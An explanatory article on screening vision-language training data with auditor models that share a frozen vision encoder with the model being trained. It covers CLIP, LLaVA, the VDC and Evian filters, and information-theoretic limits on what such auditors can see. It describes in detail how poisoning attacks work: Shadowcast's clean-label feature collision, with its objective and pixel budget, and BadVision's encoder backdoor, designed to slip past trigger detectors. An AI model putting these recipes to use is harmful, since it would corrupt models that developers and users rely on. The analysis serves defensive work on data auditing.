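# Vision-language auditors that share vision encoders with the models they protect

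## How a vision-language model screens training pairs

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can, for example, describe a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Developers train these models on large collections of images paired with text, much of it from the web and other outside sources. Some pairs contain accidental errors. An attacker may have planted others, because a small number of well-made pairs can teach a model something its developer does not want.

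One defence is to have a second vision-language model, the *auditor*, inspect the pairs before training starts and discard the suspicious ones. The model that then trains on the remaining pairs is the *target*. Both models may use the same vision encoder, which a third party trained and published. If they do, the reliability of the auditor's approval depends on how that encoder behaves.

### The parts of a vision-language model

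In the common open design, a *vision encoder* turns an image into a list of vectors, which are rows of numbers that represent its content. A *connector* converts these vectors into the format that the *language model* uses for input words. The language model receives the converted vectors together with the user's text and writes a reply. It has no access to the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail the encoder left out.

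LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a simple example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took a ready-made vision encoder $g$ and a ready-made language model, Vicuna, and joined them with a single matrix $W$. For an image $X_v$, the language model receives

$$H_v = W Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ holds vectors of the same size as those that represent words. The successor, LLaVA-1.5, has a small two-layer network in place of the matrix. According to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), its training settings are otherwise almost the same.

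*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate connector, the Q-Former. This network has a fixed set of learned query vectors that gather information from the encoder's output. It also takes in the user's instruction, so questions about colour and shape can extract different information from the same image, although both draw on the same encoder output.

### CLIP and the name "ViT-L/14"

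LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, and both produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs by *contrastive* learning. The procedure takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. It then adjusts both networks so that each image becomes more similar to its own text than to the other $N-1$ texts. For image $i$ the loss is

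$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale, and a corresponding term does the same for each text. After training, a photograph of a dog lies close to the sentence "a photo of a dog". Note that the loss rewards only those details of an image that help to tell its caption from other captions. An encoder trained this way may well discard the rest.

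In the name ViT-L/14, ViT stands for Vision Transformer, a design that cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. L stands for "large", which here means 24 layers, and 14 is the side length of each patch in pixels. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version for images of 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 336/14 = 24 patches along each side and 24 × 24 = 576 patches in all, so *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes the encoder's output as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

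### Why the encoder often stays frozen

*Visual instruction tuning* is the training step that turns these parts into an assistant. Each example consists of an image, an instruction and a good response, and the model learns to produce the response. Liu and colleagues found few such examples, so they generated 158,000 with the help of GPT-4, which received captions and object positions as text but not the images themselves. Machine-written responses like these introduce errors, so developers have a reason to audit even when they expect no attacker.

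LLaVA is trained in two stages. The first stage trains only the matrix $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model can use $W$'s output. The second stage trains $W$ and the language model together on the instruction data. The encoder stays *frozen* in both stages, meaning that its weights do not change.

Freezing the vision encoder and the language model saves a great deal of training. Dai and colleagues did this and tuned only the Q-Former, which took less than a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. They could also attach the same encoder to four different language models. *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (2023) calls this arrangement a key strength of the design.

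Freezing has a drawback for auditing because it leaves the encoder in the finished target identical, weight for weight, to the public file from which the developer loaded it. The auditor can contain the same file, and an attacker can download it. Some developers train the encoder along with the rest of the model, which leaves it only similar to the public one. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), for instance, fine-tuned an entire LLaVA-1.5 model on about 1.4 million examples. The term *shared encoder* covers only encoders with identical weights.

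### Which models use which encoder

Developers often reuse vision encoders. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version, as do projects that build on LLaVA-1.5. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), one of these projects, trains a model to describe what two images have in common and how they differ. The 2026 fine-tuning experiment above also started from the 336-pixel encoder. All four InstructBLIP models share an encoder with a different design, ViT-g/14.

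Newer open models have partly moved away from CLIP. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) uses a frozen encoder from SigLIP, a successor to CLIP trained to classify each combination of image and text separately as a match or not. Alibaba trained an encoder from scratch for Qwen2.5-VL (2025), but for Qwen3-VL (2025) it started with SigLIP 2 and trained it further.

Data filters use encoders from the same pool. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for poisoned data with frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 encoders, which are smaller relatives of ViT-L/14 and use 32-pixel patches. An auditor and its target can therefore overlap without anyone planning it.

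### Poisoned pairs

A *poisoned pair* is an image-text pair that someone placed in the training data to teach the target something its developer does not want. Li and colleagues consider targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks. In targeted poisoning, the model learns a false association, for example that pictures of one politician show another. In a backdoor attack, the association takes effect only when a *backdoor trigger* appears in the input. For example, the model might call every object an airplane when the photograph has a small white square in the corner.

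It matters to an auditor whether the text in a poisoned pair is true. In a *mismatched-label* poison it is false, as when a photograph of a cat is captioned "a dog". In a *clean-label* poison the text correctly describes what a person sees. A photograph of a cat is captioned "a cat", but the attacker has altered the pixels slightly so that the encoder produces vectors typical of a dog. The target model then learns to attach the word "cat" to dogs. Shadowcast, a 2024 attack on vision-language models, relies on clean-label pairs.

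Researchers usually describe a filter by its *recall*, the share of poisoned pairs it removes, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of clean pairs it removes. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, a filter with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate removes 990 poisoned pairs and 4,950 clean ones.

Recall counts all poisons equally, whatever their strength, so high recall does not guarantee protection. In a test with the ToxicTextCLIP attack, Li and colleagues' own filter removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack worked about as well on the resulting model as on one trained without a filter.

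### An auditor step by step: VDC

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the Versatile Data Cleanser for image-classification datasets, in which the text is a short label. The method builds on the observation that in both accidentally mislabelled images and typical poisoned images, the label does not match the picture. VDC checks for this mismatch regardless of its cause.

An attacker might add a white square to a photograph of a cat and label it "airplane". VDC would process this image-label pair as follows.

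1. *Question generation.* VDC prepares questions from the label alone. Two are general and come from a fixed list, such as "Describe the image briefly." The others are specific to the label, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) writes them in advance so that a correct label leads to the answer "yes". For "airplane", one such question is whether the object in the image is designed for flying.
2. *Question answering.* A vision-language model, InstructBLIP, answers each question about the image. In the example it would describe a cat and answer "no" to the question about flying.
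3. *Comparison.* For the label-specific questions, VDC searches the answer for the word "yes" or "no". For the general ones, ChatGPT judges whether the description and the label refer to the same object. The score of the pair is the share of answers that fit the label, and VDC removes the pair if the score is below 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, Zhu and colleagues used two general and four specific questions. VDC keeps a pair if at least three of the six answers fit the label. The cat labeled "airplane" would fail with or without the white square. The check therefore doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, which in the experiments ranged from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels to a faint "Hello Kitty" overlay and an almost invisible warping of the image.

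Only the second step involves the image, so all of VDC's information about the image comes through InstructBLIP's encoder. That encoder is ViT-g/14, whichever of the four InstructBLIP variants the experiments used. It is easy to replace, because the public code from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues for *VDC* lets users swap InstructBLIP for other models, including LLaVA. When the researchers substituted Otter, recall stayed above 96% for every attack they tried.

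With InstructBLIP, VDC's recall on CIFAR-10 averaged 99.91% across six attacks. Its false-positive rate was 2.75% under every attack, as expected from a method that judges each pair in isolation, since the verdict on a clean pair does not depend on poisons elsewhere in the dataset. VDC did far worse in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, where it removed an average of 46.9% of the poisons across 19 attacks, many of them with plausible text.

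The earlier result comes from a narrow set of conditions. Zhu and colleagues gave every poisoned pair a wrong label, even for SIG, an attack designed to work without false labels. They state that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label backdoors because it needs an inconsistency between image and label. The experiments also did not test a shared encoder, since the target was a ResNet-18, a small image classifier that has no encoder in common with InstructBLIP.

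### Newer auditors

Instruction data are harder to audit than labels, since a response may run to a paragraph and be wrong in only one clause. *Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores different parts of each response separately. A large language model marks the inferences ("the room feels cozy") and the claims that require outside knowledge ("this is a Bauhaus-style lamp"). It then rewrites the response as a plain description of what is visible, so a dress described as likely a wedding dress becomes a white dress. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives one to five points each for the logic of the inferences, the accuracy of the factual claims, and the agreement between the description and the image. The examples with the highest mean scores go into the training set.

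For their benchmark, Jia and colleagues collected 300,000 examples and used a language model to insert subtle faults into the text of 250,000 of them, typically a wrong colour, an object that is not in the image, or a hasty conclusion. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small target model, averaged 70.2 across benchmarks after training on the 10,000 examples that Evian ranked highest, compared with 63.8 after training on all 300,000.

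This is good evidence that Evian finds flawed text, but the faults were all in the text, so it doesn't show whether Evian detects altered images. The scoring rule could even favour a careful attacker, because a clean-label poison with true and well-reasoned text could score higher than a faithful but plain caption. A response without inferences or factual claims receives two points on each of those scales, so the plain caption reaches only (2 + 2 + 5)/3 = 3.

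Evian's auditor and its target both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so Jia and colleagues tested whether a shared bias might explain the gain. They repeated the experiment with InternVL2-2B, a target from outside that family, and Evian kept its advantage. This shows that the selected data is useful to a target unrelated to the auditor, but not whether auditor and target overlook the same faults. The researchers acknowledge that Evian may inherit blind spots from the models it runs on.

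Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, return to image classification and give the generative models a smaller role. ChatGPT writes ten prompts for each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turns them into 500 pictures. Together with a small set of trusted images, these pictures train a ResNet-50 classifier, which then examines the suspect dataset. The classifier accepts an image if its prediction matches the label and its *Gini impurity* is low. This quantity is

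$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and it equals zero when all the probability falls on one class. The accepted images serve as further training data, and the cycle repeats until more than half of the previously accepted images have become less certain. No vision-language model takes part in the final verdict. MISF nonetheless has the same scope as VDC: it finds labels that do not fit, and Chen and colleagues leave faults with unchanged labels as an open problem.

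The protected model can also help screen its own training data. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) showed that fine-tuning a vision-language model on corrupted instruction data made it better at identifying clean examples. The corruption consisted of ordinary faults such as incorrect answers, whereas an attacker would choose faults more carefully.

Suppose a developer runs VDC with LLaVA-1.5 in place of InstructBLIP, and the target is another LLaVA-1.5 with the same frozen encoder. If both models process an image at the same resolution, the auditor bases its answers on the same 576 vectors that the target will learn from. It is therefore unclear what the auditor's approval proves.

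## What an auditor and a target have in common when they use one encoder

The auditor's approval proves nothing about a detail that the shared encoder leaves out, because the auditor receives the image only through that encoder. This holds for any language model and any prompt.

### When two images have the same encoding

Let $F$ be the encoder, $x$ an image and $t$ its text. The auditor's verdict depends on the image only through $F(x)$. It therefore has the form $a(F(x), t)$, where $a$ stands for everything after the encoder, including the connector, the language model and the prompt. If a second image $x'$ has the same encoding, then

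$$F(x) = F(x') \;\Rightarrow\; a(F(x), t) = a(F(x'), t) \quad \text{for every text } t.$$

Suppose the text is true of $x'$ and false of $x$. The auditor must then either accept both pairs or reject both, so it misjudges one of them. If the model samples its replies, the equation holds for the probability of each reply.

Like the auditor, the target cannot distinguish $x$ from $x'$ during training if the encoder $F$ is frozen. The pair $(x, t)$ changes the target's weights exactly as $(x', t)$ would, because the trainable part receives the same encoding in both cases. If the developer also trains $F$, two images that began with the same encoding may end up with different ones.

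Information theory extends the argument from single images to details. Let $D$ be a detail, such as the time shown on a watch, and let $R$ be a model's reply to a fixed question about it. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. According to the data-processing inequality,

$$I(D; R) \le I(D; F(X)),$$

where $X$ is the image. If the encoding reveals nothing about the time, neither does the reply. A stronger language model may guess that a watch in an advertisement shows ten past ten, which is often right, but it would make the same guess about a watch that shows four o'clock.

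### When the encodings are only close

Two different photographs rarely have exactly the same encoding. Suppose the auditor computes a score $s$ and accepts a pair when $s$ is positive. If a change in the encoding can change the score by at most $L$ times as much, then

$$|s(F(x), t) - s(F(x'), t)| \le L \, \lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert.$$

The two verdicts must agree whenever the score for $x$ is larger in absolute value than the right-hand side. But $L$ can be very large for a neural network, so a small difference in the encoding may still change the verdict. Close encodings therefore tend to get the same verdict, but the argument doesn't prove that they will.

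Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, showed how much information a model can extract from small differences in an encoder's output. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder. One test used pairs of photographs that differ in whether an object is to the left or the right of another. CLIP matched both photographs to the correct captions in 1.9% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

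CLIP matches images with text using a single summary vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives all 576 patch vectors. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector reduced its accuracy on this test to 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with all the patches. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data did not help. The encoder had captured the difference between left and right, but CLIP's matching procedure did not use it.

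A language model can make up for some damage to the encoding. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and two related designs, all built on CLIP ViT-L/14. Inside the encoder, they blocked the exchange of information between the patches that showed one part of an object, such as a cat's ear, and the rest of the image. The language model still identified the part almost as well as before. Identification collapsed only when they blocked the same exchange in the language model too. This is compatible with the inequality above, since the vectors of the other patches still contained the surrounding context and the language model could combine those vectors itself.

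A shared encoder sets the same upper limit on the visual information available to both models, but each may lose different details after that. This can happen at the connector, where an auditor may lose a detail that the target keeps. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector and found that 40–60% of them changed.

### CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) is the best-known search for images that CLIP confuses. Tong and colleagues encoded photographs from two large collections with CLIP ViT-L/14 and with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They kept pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They called these *CLIP-blind pairs*.

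The researchers built a test called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) from 150 such pairs. It has 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini solved more than 25% of the pairs.

That figure is also the highest expected score for a model that cannot tell the two images apart. Such a model answers "left" with the same probability $p$ for both images, so it gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1/4. Li, Koh and Du later rewrote the MMVP questions as captions, and LLaVA-1.5 then solved 36.0% of the pairs. LLaMA-3-V, which has the same frozen encoder and a different language model, solved 50.0%, and CLIP itself solved 14.0%. The encoder must therefore record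 at least some of the differences in "CLIP-blind" pairs, a name that describes CLIP's summary vector better than what LLaVA receives.

Recent models do much better, though not uniformly. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 87.7% of the MMVP questions correctly and solved 77.3% of the pairs. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 47.3% of the pairs, but the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved only 20.7%. A model can also score better on MMVP and still have weak vision. On the 85 visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved nine problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three.

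Tong and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's weaknesses reappear in models built on it. They used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, count, and state (for example, open or closed). Across these patterns, the accuracies of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP each had a correlation above 0.7 with CLIP's. This fits the idea that the models inherit CLIP's blind spots, but nine patterns is a small sample, and some patterns may be harder for any model.

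### A false caption that neither model can check

A shared blind spot can cause harm even if no image is altered. Suppose the encoder does not record which way a dog faces. A dataset has 1,000 photographs of dogs, 500 facing left and 500 facing right, with captions that correctly state the direction. Someone then adds 200 photographs of left-facing dogs with the caption "a dog facing right".

The auditor can confirm that there is a dog in each picture, but it can judge the direction only from the wording. If it accepts 90% of such captions, it rejects 20 of the 200 false ones and 100 of the 1,000 true ones, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 10%. On a detail that the encoder doesn't record, the two rates are always equal if the wording gives no clue to whether a caption is true.

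The target trains on the remaining captions, 630 with "right" and 450 with "left". It cannot link either word to the pictures, so it learns how common each word is. Because "right" appears in 58% of the captions, the target will answer "right" for every dog when prompted for the most likely direction. The audit did not change this percentage, which was also 58% in the original captions (700 of 1,200).

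A target that could distinguish the directions would have learned to answer "left" for left-facing dogs even without an audit, because 500 of the captions for those dogs contained "left" and 200 contained "right". An auditor with a suitable encoder of its own could have removed the 200 false captions. The actual target would still have been unable to tell the directions apart, but it would no longer have favoured one of them.

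Real cases are less clear-cut, because encoders usually retain some trace of a detail. In counting, for example, *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that the share of exactly correct answers on photographs with 8 to 80 objects ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 52.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. An auditor with similar accuracy would struggle to reject a caption that says 43 birds when there are 47. But the error may arise after encoding, since *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work that traces the counting problem to the step where the model turns visual information into number words.

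Filters that compare an image with its caption through CLIP can also miss errors in long captions. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) took 22,000 images with long captions and made each caption false in some detail. The median CLIP similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. In 43% of cases the similarity did not change, because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the false detail came later. A target whose language model processes the whole caption would still learn from the false detail.

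### Common-mode failures and coincidences

In engineering, a *common-mode failure* occurs when two safeguards fail on the same case for the same underlying reason. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each out of action on 1% of days. If they fail independently, both are out on 0.01% of days. But if they share a power cable that causes half of each pump's failures, both are out on at least 0.5% of days, about 50 times as often. Adding a third pump on the same cable would hardly help, because a cable failure would stop all three.

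In the dog example, the two safeguards are the audit and the target's ability to learn from the correctly captioned pictures, and the encoder corresponds to the cable.

Two auditors can also fail together by coincidence. For example, one might accept a false caption because its encoder does not record the relevant detail, while the other, which has a different encoder, accepts it because it misses the word "not". The error correlation measures how much more often two auditors err together than independent auditors would, but it does not distinguish a common cause from other reasons for erring on the same image-caption pairs. The cause matters to the developer because a new encoder would help the first auditor but would not fix the second one's mistake.

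A wrong answer alone does not show where the error arose. To find out, *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images. For each error, it tested whether the vectors that represent the image inside the language model favoured the correct word, such as "red", over the alternatives. If they did, the model had the evidence but failed to use it.

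By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's came from unused evidence. The test can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which means missing evidence caused at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39.0% of Qwen's. For questions like these, changing the auditor's language model could remove more of its errors than changing its encoder. The study did not cover orientation or count, where the encoder may matter more. *Seen but Unsaid* also warns that tests of this type can overstate how much a model's answers are grounded in the image.

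Errors that arise after the encoder are not necessarily independent either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined six vision-language models, some with CLIP, one with SigLIP and others with encoders of their own. It used 83 examples chosen because Qwen3-VL's answers barely reacted to changes in the image. A simple classifier using any one model's encoder could tell changed images from unchanged ones in 72–79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, yet the answers of all six models rarely changed. Since the encoders differed and all captured the change to some extent, the common weakness must arise after the encoder. An auditor can therefore share a failure with its target even if it uses a different encoder.

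### Degrees of sharing

Identical weights are not quite enough for the exact argument. What the language model receives can be written as

$$F(x) = E_\ell(P(x)),$$

where $P$ resizes and crops the image and $E_\ell$ gives the encoder's output at layer $\ell$. Two models with the same frozen weights share $F$ only if they also use the same $P$ and $\ell$. If the auditor crops each image to its central square while the target adds a border to make it square, an object at the edge reaches only the target. If the auditor shrinks images more than the target does, small lettering may be legible only to the target.

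The layer each model reads from matters because each layer computes its output from the one before. If two images have identical vectors at one layer, their vectors will be identical at every later layer, but images whose vectors differ at an early layer can have identical vectors later. An auditor that reads all the vectors from an earlier layer than the target therefore has access to at least as much information as the target. According to *VisualScratchpad* (2026), CLIP's early layers mainly represent colours and simple patterns, its middle layers objects, and its late layers whole scenes.

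Once the weights differ, the exact argument no longer applies, and what the auditor and target have in common depends on how similar their encoders still are. The most closely related encoders start from the same weights and are then trained further. FARE and Sim-CLIP, for example, are versions of CLIP trained to resist altered images while keeping their output close to the original, so that they fit into existing models. They probably keep many of CLIP's blind spots on ordinary photographs.

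This restriction may also preserve some of CLIP's weakness against altered images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, rebuilt LLaVA on encoders without it. Under strong attacks, the rebuilt model's captions scored on average 28 points higher on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, than those of models with restricted encoders. The new encoders were also trained against such attacks at a much larger scale, so removing the restriction may not account for the whole gain.

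More distantly related encoders share only a design, some training data or a training method. Tong and colleagues tested several of them on a version of MMVP in which the encoder must match two images to two captions. The table gives the percentage of pairs each encoder solved.

| Encoder | Relation to the first encoder | Orientation | Count | State | All nine patterns |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
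| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 px | – | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 px | same design, higher resolution | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, 224 px | same design, other training data | 13.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 23.7 |
| EVA01 ViT-g/14, 224 px | different design | 6.7 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14, 224 px | different design and loss | 26.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 37.8 |

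Training the same design on new data seems to have made a large difference for state and none for orientation. EVA01, which changes the design but keeps the basic method, was also very weak on orientation and count. Encoders that learn from web captions may all miss details that captions seldom mention, even if their training collections overlap only in part. SigLIP, which also learns by matching images with texts, did better overall but still failed on most pairs.

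These numbers are rough because each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) advises against interpreting single patterns. The test also measures CLIP-style matching with a summary vector, which underestimates what a language model can extract from the patches.

Two encoders can have similar average scores but make different mistakes. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), two MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 encoders, one trained on 400 million pairs and the other on 2.5 billion, reached overall scores of 45.9 and 46.1, but they could have failed on the same questions or on different ones. For altered images, the equivalent question is about *transfer*, the degree to which an image made to mislead one encoder also misleads another.

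DINOv2 is less similar to CLIP because it is trained without captions. It separates the CLIP-blind pairs because Tong and colleagues selected pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates. When they mixed its features into LLaVA's, the model did better on MMVP but became worse at following instructions. They did not select pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates, which may be just as common, so DINOv2 could provide a second opinion but is not necessarily a better encoder.

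### An encoder compromised before either model was built

The encoder faults described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also tamper with an encoder and publish it for others to use. Liu and Zhang (2025) demonstrated this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* with an attack called BadVision. The attacker picks a target picture, such as a cat on a rug, and modifies the encoder so that any image with a certain faint pattern is encoded like that picture.

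The attacker first leaves the encoder unchanged and looks for a pattern that moves the encodings of many different images towards that of the cat. The pattern may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people do not notice it. The attacker then keeps the pattern fixed and fine-tunes the encoder so that it gives images with the pattern an encoding like the cat's, encodes images without it as before, and does not react to other, similar patterns. The last aim is meant to defeat detection methods that search for hidden triggers.

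Liu and Zhang needed only 5,000 images to plant backdoors in the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and the EVA encoder of MiniGPT-4. When the trigger pattern was present, the models described the attacker's picture instead of the real one in 98–100% of cases. The same kind of pattern succeeded on only 10–53% of images when the CLIP encoder was intact. LLaVA's results on eight benchmarks were on average 77.6% worse with the pattern. Without it they fell by just 1.4 points, so ordinary testing would hardly reveal the backdoor. DECREE, a method for finding backdoors in encoders, did not flag either encoder.

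Liu and Zhang built the attack with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and it worked equally well on the 13-billion version without further training. If one of these models were the auditor and the other the target, both would have the backdoor. The auditor would then accept the caption "a cat on a rug" for a photograph of a bus if the photograph contained the backdoor's pattern. Liu and Zhang did not test data screening, but this follows from the shared encoder weights.

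The attacker does not need a poisoned pair. The backdoor comes with the encoder file, so the target has it even if all the training data is clean. An auditor with a different, intact encoder could reject every poisoned pair without removing the backdoor.

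## Which poisoned pairs a shared encoder hides and which it exposes

An auditor that shares the target's encoder misses false statements about details that the encoder does not record. It often catches altered images, however, because the attacker alters an image to change its encoding, and the auditor receives the changed encoding too.

A target with a frozen encoder $F$ learns from a pair $(x, t)$ only through $F(x)$ and $t$, and an auditor that shares $F$ receives both. An auditor with an unrelated encoder $G$ receives $t$ and $G(x)$, which may contain no trace of what the attacker changed.

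The shared encoder therefore gives the auditor access to everything that affects the target, but whether the auditor detects the poison depends on the kind of poison and the questions used in the audit.

### Shadowcast

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presented a clean-label attack on vision-language models. The attacker wants the model to describe users' images of an *original concept*, such as Donald Trump, as a *destination concept*, such as Joe Biden.

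A poisoned pair starts with an ordinary photograph $x_d$ of the destination concept and a text that describes it and names the concept. The attacker then changes the photograph slightly so that its encoding approaches that of a photograph $x_o$ of the original concept. This is a *feature collision*. The altered photograph $x_p$ makes the distance

$$\lVert F(x_p) - F(x_o) \rVert_2$$

as small as possible, subject to

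$$\lVert x_p - x_d \rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

The second condition limits the change in each colour value to 8 out of 255, as in BadVision. The picture still looks like Biden, and the text about Biden is still true. But the target receives an encoding that resembles Trump's with the Biden text, and it learns to connect the two. When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of Trump, the model identifies him as Biden without needing a backdoor trigger.

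Xu and colleagues tried four tasks. Two replace one label with another: Trump with Biden, and a car's "check engine" light with its "low fuel" light. The other two, which they call persuasion attacks, attach a misleading claim to a kind of picture. One makes the model describe hamburgers and fries as healthy, and the other makes it describe video games as good for children's physical health.

The main target was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 with its vision encoder frozen. The researchers fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean pairs, each an image with a detailed description, plus 5 to 200 poisoned pairs. They tested it on 200 new photographs of each original concept.

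About 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, were enough to raise the success rate above 60% on the label tasks. With more than 50, the rate exceeded 95% for Trump and Biden and 80% for the warning lights. The model's scores on two standard question-answering benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

The persuasion attacks also worked, although their success is harder to define. GPT-3.5 classified whether each answer supported the false claim, and its labels matched those of human raters in 99% of the cases they checked. On the video-game task, the model trained only on clean data already described playing video games as healthy for about half of the test images, so the attack strengthened an existing tendency.

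Ordinary image processing did not reliably stop the attack. When the researchers compressed all training images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, the attack still worked on three of the four tasks. It also worked despite random resizing and cropping during training.

Knowing the target's encoder made the attack stronger but was not essential. Xu and colleagues also altered images with the encoders of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, another open vision-language model, and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack was weaker overall, but its success generally rose with the number of poisoned pairs, except on the junk-food task with images altered using MiniGPT-v2's encoder.

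The claim that people cannot spot the poisoned images has less support. Xu and colleagues describe the images as visually indistinguishable from the originals and print several examples, but their human raters assessed the trained models' answers, not the images. The claim is still plausible because the attack allows only small pixel changes.

### What each auditor receives

A person inspecting a Shadowcast pair with a picture of Biden would recognise him, read a true description of him and accept the pair.

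An auditor with an unrelated encoder $G$ should also accept the pair. If the alteration barely affects $G$, then $G(x_p) \approx G(x_d)$, and the auditor in effect examines an unaltered photograph of Biden with an accurate caption. A more accurate encoder wouldn't help, because the auditor is already right about what the picture shows.

For an auditor with the target's encoder, $F(x_p) \approx F(x_o)$. Close encodings tend to get the same verdict, so the auditor should treat the poisoned pair like an unaltered photograph of Trump with a caption about Biden. Sharing an encoder helps in this case because a competent auditor should reject such a plain mismatch.

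Training adjusts the target to make each word of the text more probable, given the encoding and the preceding words. If the target gives a word the probability $p$, the direct push towards that word is proportional to $1-p$. For example, if the untrained target gives "Biden" a probability of 2% for a Trump-like encoding, the push is proportional to 0.98. If the probability were 90%, the push would be proportional to 0.10. A pair that strongly changes the target therefore has text to which the untrained target gives a low probability, and an auditor built from the same model can measure that probability.

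Both arguments are inferences. Xu and colleagues did not test any defence and leave defences to future research. A simple experiment could test the arguments directly by showing poisoned images made for LLaVA-1.5 to a copy of the model that has not been trained on them and asking whether each text fits its image.

### Why the auditor might still accept the pair

The collision may be incomplete, because each colour value can change by at most 8. The encoding of the altered picture may end up somewhere between those of Biden and Trump, and an auditor might then still recognise Biden. One such pair would have little effect on the target, but 50 of them all push it in the same direction. Li and colleagues built their filter on the observation that a poisoned set must have a strong combined influence, even if each pair looks harmless. An auditor that judges pairs one by one, as VDC does, cannot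 measure that combined influence.

To detect the mismatch, the auditor also has to use the part of the encoding where the collision occurs. LLaVA-1.5 receives CLIP's patch vectors, and an alteration that changes them may not change CLIP's summary vector as much. A similarity filter that compares summary vectors from CLIP ViT-L/14 might therefore still miss the mismatch, even though it has the same weights as LLaVA's encoder.

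Whether the auditor rejects a pair then depends largely on its questions. One of the Shadowcast texts describes Biden in a suit and tie, speaking from a podium. An auditor with VDC's scoring rule might ask six questions about this pair. A typical photograph of Trump would pass the three about the man, the suit and the podium. Even if the auditor answers "no" to the other three, which are about the speaker's identity, the score is 3/6, just enough for VDC to keep the pair. It would be better to ask a single question about who the speaker is and reject any pair that fails it.

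The published persuasive texts include visible details that an auditor can check, even though "healthy" is a judgement. One text praises a meal for its avocados, tomatoes and zucchini. If the picture's encoding is close to that of a hamburger with fries, the auditor can find the mismatch by checking for those ingredients. The video-game task offers fewer such clues. A text about focused children having fun fits a game console as well as a football pitch, so only the words for the sport and the outdoor setting reveal the mismatch.

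An auditor built from the target's entire model can also share its biases. The clean LLaVA-1.5 described video games as healthy about half the time, so it might accept the poisoned text even if it identified the console. Replacing only the language model could correct this bias while keeping the shared vision encoder, which exposes the altered image.

### Tests in the target's own feature space

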